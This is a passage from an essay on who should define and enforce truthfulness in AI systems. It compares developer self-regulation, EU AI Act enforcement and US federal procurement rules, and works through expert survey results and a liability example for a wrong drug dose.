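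Evans and colleagues also warn that political interests could capture these institutions. A government might appoint friendly adjudicators, and later adjudicators might treat their rulings as precedents. A captured certifier could approve only "brainwashed" systems, and a captured adjudicator could censor one claim at a time. As a safeguard, they propose letting AI systems express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, such as a note that the official body would probably call the claim false. They also propose basing rulings on evidence instead of precedent.

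They are somewhat reassured that the rules would not restrict human speech. That is less reassuring now than it was in 2021, because so many people write with AI. A rule about what a model may state also affects the essays and articles it revises.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

Developers already have their own standards. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes honesty and transparency among its five main values. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI presents the document as part of its governance, along with tests before release, published reports on each system and a network of people who probe its models for faults.

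A company can change its own rules quickly and train its models to follow them. OpenAI's release of a model that gave slightly fewer correct answers on SimpleQA but far fewer wrong ones shows that self-regulation can work. But the company writes the standard, runs most of the tests and decides what to publish. Users who get a false answer can complain or switch to a competitor only if they notice the error. Evans and colleagues expect markets to supply too little truthfulness for this reason, and because many of the benefits go to people who aren't customers, such as an author who copies a reference from a customer's paper.

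### What the EU can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems. For a large company, it is 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

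Whether these powers cover false answers depends largely on scale. The strictest duties concern "systemic risks" from the most advanced models. A voluntary code sets out one way to comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of its safety chapter, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models but not to the AI systems companies build with them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation might include persuading people of a conspiracy theory, but an ordinary mistake about a drug fits none of the four risks.

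Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. ALLAI (2025) adds risks to societal well-being, such as harm to democratic processes. One wrong dose would not be a systemic risk, but if a model answered 50 million questions about doses in a year and got one in 1,000 wrong, the resulting 50,000 wrong doses could plausibly be a systemic risk to public health. The provider would make that judgement first, and the Commission could dispute it.

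So far, the Commission has focused on other issues. The first enforcement test concerns incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Cornelißen notes that the spokesman who mentioned recalls in September was answering a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents.

The Commission also has few people to test accuracy. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Testing 20 models in 100 narrow fields, with the 299 questions per field calculated earlier, would produce about 600,000 answers to grade, so the unit will probably have to rely mostly on companies' own results.

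Anyone can report a suspected breach, and whistleblowers and companies that build on a model have separate channels for doing so. A provider can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. But none of these routes entitles a patient to a ruling on whether a particular answer was false.

### Truth-seeking as a condition of purchase

The US government explicitly asks for truthful models only when it is the customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo from the White House budget office, Vought (2025) tells agencies how to carry it out. The language models they buy must be "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledging uncertainty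 where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The models must also be ideologically neutral.

It is sensible to ask models to acknowledge uncertainty, which Kalai and colleagues want tests to reward. But the memo doesn't define reliable information or set an acceptable error rate. No model is always truthful, and even Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on AA-Omniscience, gets about 12% of that test's hard questions wrong. If every model breaks a rule, whoever enforces it can choose which company to punish. Given the order's title, companies might reasonably expect officials to scrutinize answers about race or gender more than wrong dates.

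The memo relies mainly on documents from the seller, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training and test results. Agencies can ask for more, including accuracy scores, and must let their staff report outputs that break the rules. If a seller refuses to fix a problem, the agency can end the contract. The memo names no appeal route, so the seller would presumably use the ordinary contract dispute process. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

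The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance on the principles in May. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did so in October, although the memo doesn't bind national security systems.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has written a standard contract clause for AI. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version took effect on 19 October. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially reduces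 truthfulness. They have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

"Reasonable efforts" is a fairer standard than constant truthfulness and resembles the negligence test that Evans and colleagues proposed. But the government may test a model for truthfulness and for "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend its use at any time. The government is therefore the customer, and it also sets the standard, runs the test and imposes the penalty. The clause gives the government no direct control over what models tell the public, though a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions might release the federal version to everyone. The clause remains in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has no date yet.

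| | Who defines reliability | Who tests | Who can challenge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own rules | The company | Mostly the company | Users can complain or leave |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The provider first, subject to the Commission | The provider, and the Commission if it chooses | Anyone can report a breach; providers can go to court over a fine |
| US federal purchasing | The White House and the purchasing agency | The seller, and the government if it chooses | Agency staff can report outputs; sellers can dispute a contract decision |

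### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists about 24 AI risks, including who is most vulnerable to each one and who is responsible for addressing it. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran in late 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

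False information that AI systems inadvertently generate or spread ranked fifth for severity, with an average of 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. Experts gave it a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments add no further safeguards. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global breakdown of truth and trust. With practical safeguards, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%.

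These figures summarise expert judgement, and nobody in the study counted injuries or losses from false answers. Only 71 panel members reported expertise in false information. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. When members of the whole panel each chose the three risks that concerned them most, false information did not make the top five. An average can also hide disagreement. If ten of the 71 had said 60% and the rest 5%, the average would still be about 12.8%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a strong forecasting record do.

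For nearly all 24 risks, the median expert rated users and the affected public 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as regulators, were rated 4 or 5 for responsibility, while the affected public was mostly rated 2 or 3. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, calls this "a responsibility gap". Aviation has the same gap, since passengers are exposed to crashes that engineers and regulators must prevent, but it also has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability.

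The ratings don't establish who should be liable for a particular wrong answer, because the study's definition of responsibility combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm. For example, a developer may be best placed to reduce errors in general, while a doctor is best placed to catch one before it reaches a patient.

### Who pays for a wrong dose

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an AI system. A doctor asks it for the dose of drug A for a patient with kidney disease, and it gives the normal dose, which is twice what this patient can tolerate. The doctor prescribes that dose and the patient is injured. The patient might claim against the developer, the hospital or the doctor.

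To see how each option changes the incentive to check, suppose doctors ask 100,000 such questions a year and get 200 wrong answers, each of which does $50,000 of harm if nobody catches it. Looking up a dose in a drug reference takes $3 of a doctor's time and catches 90% of the errors. The developer could halve the number of errors by spending $400,000 a year on training and testing. (All these figures are invented.)

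| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Developer only | $0.4 million | $5.0 million | $5.4 million |
| Doctors only | $0.3 million | $1.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Both | $0.7 million | $0.5 million | $1.2 million |

If the doctor is liable, an unchecked answer costs the doctor $100 on average, so a $3 check is well worth it. Courts already hold lawyers similarly responsible for their filings. But the developer has little reason to improve the model unless customers can compare error rates. Doctors may also become careless because errors are rare. If they caught only half of the errors, the total cost would be $5.3 million with doctors' checks alone, and the developer's work would save a further $2.1 million. If a hospital allows 30 seconds per prescription, the doctor would also be liable for errors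 despite not having chosen the workload.

If the developer is liable, it will pay for the improvements, but doctors will lose their financial reason to check the answers. The developer would then face expected damages of $50 per question, probably far more than it earns from an answer. It might require doctors to check answers as a condition of use, or stop answering medical questions, even for people who have no better source.

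The law may also not treat a wrong answer as a defective product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A court might see AI advice differently, since a 2024 EU directive counts software as a product.

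If the hospital is liable, it has a reason to arrange both kinds of care. It can choose a system with fewer errors, give doctors time to check its output, and negotiate compensation from the developer. A small clinic has less bargaining power and would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. Similarly, the main contractor remains responsible for meeting the requirements of GSA's clause even when subcontractors do part of the work.

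In this case, it would probably be best to let the patient claim from the hospital, and let the hospital recover money from the developer if comparable models would have avoided the error. The hospital and the developer would then both have a reason to take care, and the patient would need to pursue only the hospital. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, nobody may end up being responsible. To claim from the developer, the hospital would need a log of the question, the answer and the model version.

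If the patient had asked a chatbot at home, no hospital or doctor would have been there to check the answer, so the case for making the developer liable would be much stronger. But if the chatbot ran on a downloaded open-weight model, there might be nobody the patient could practically sue.

### One standard or several

A single central standard makes models easy to compare, and the body that sets it can pay for expert testing that smaller bodies couldn't afford. It works best where informed people rarely disagree, as with established drug doses or whether a court case exists. The main danger is that its mistakes affect every model at once. In March 2020, the World Health Organization stated that COVID-19 was not airborne. If all AI systems had been bound by that statement, they would have given the same wrong answer, and the scientists who disagreed would have found it harder to be heard.

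A procedural standard would instead require a system to show its evidence, state its uncertainty and correct its mistakes, without fixing its conclusions. A system could then have said that COVID-19 was airborne, as long as it gave its evidence and mentioned the official view. But someone would still have to judge the evidence. An answer that recommends ginger over chemotherapy could cite a real but worthless study and express modest confidence. Whoever rejects that answer has to decide that the study is worthless, which gives them much of the power the procedure was meant to remove. Requiring them to publish their reasons would still be an improvement, because others could then challenge them.

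Participatory bodies would give that power to a wider group. Evans and colleagues suggest decentralised evaluation modelled on Wikipedia, which may be harder to capture because its many contributors are dispersed and hard to identify. But adding participants helps only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but this falls to about 16% if each has a 45% chance. The public is better placed to decide questions of value, such as how cautious a medical system should be, than questions of fact, such as whether a drug is safe.

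Independent evaluators could also compete in what Evans and colleagues call a regulatory market, where a government sets the required standard and licenses private regulators to enforce it. Competition should keep costs down, but developers may shop around for a lenient evaluator. Suppose there are five evaluators, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing a bad model. If a developer can try all five and needs only one pass, a bad model gets through 41% of the time. If a majority must pass the model, the figure is 0.9%, as with the five checkers earlier. Assigning one evaluator at random would cost less than using all five, and a bad model would get through 10% of the time. But if all five use the same test questions or the same AI grader, they may all pass the same bad models, and requiring a majority will hardly help.
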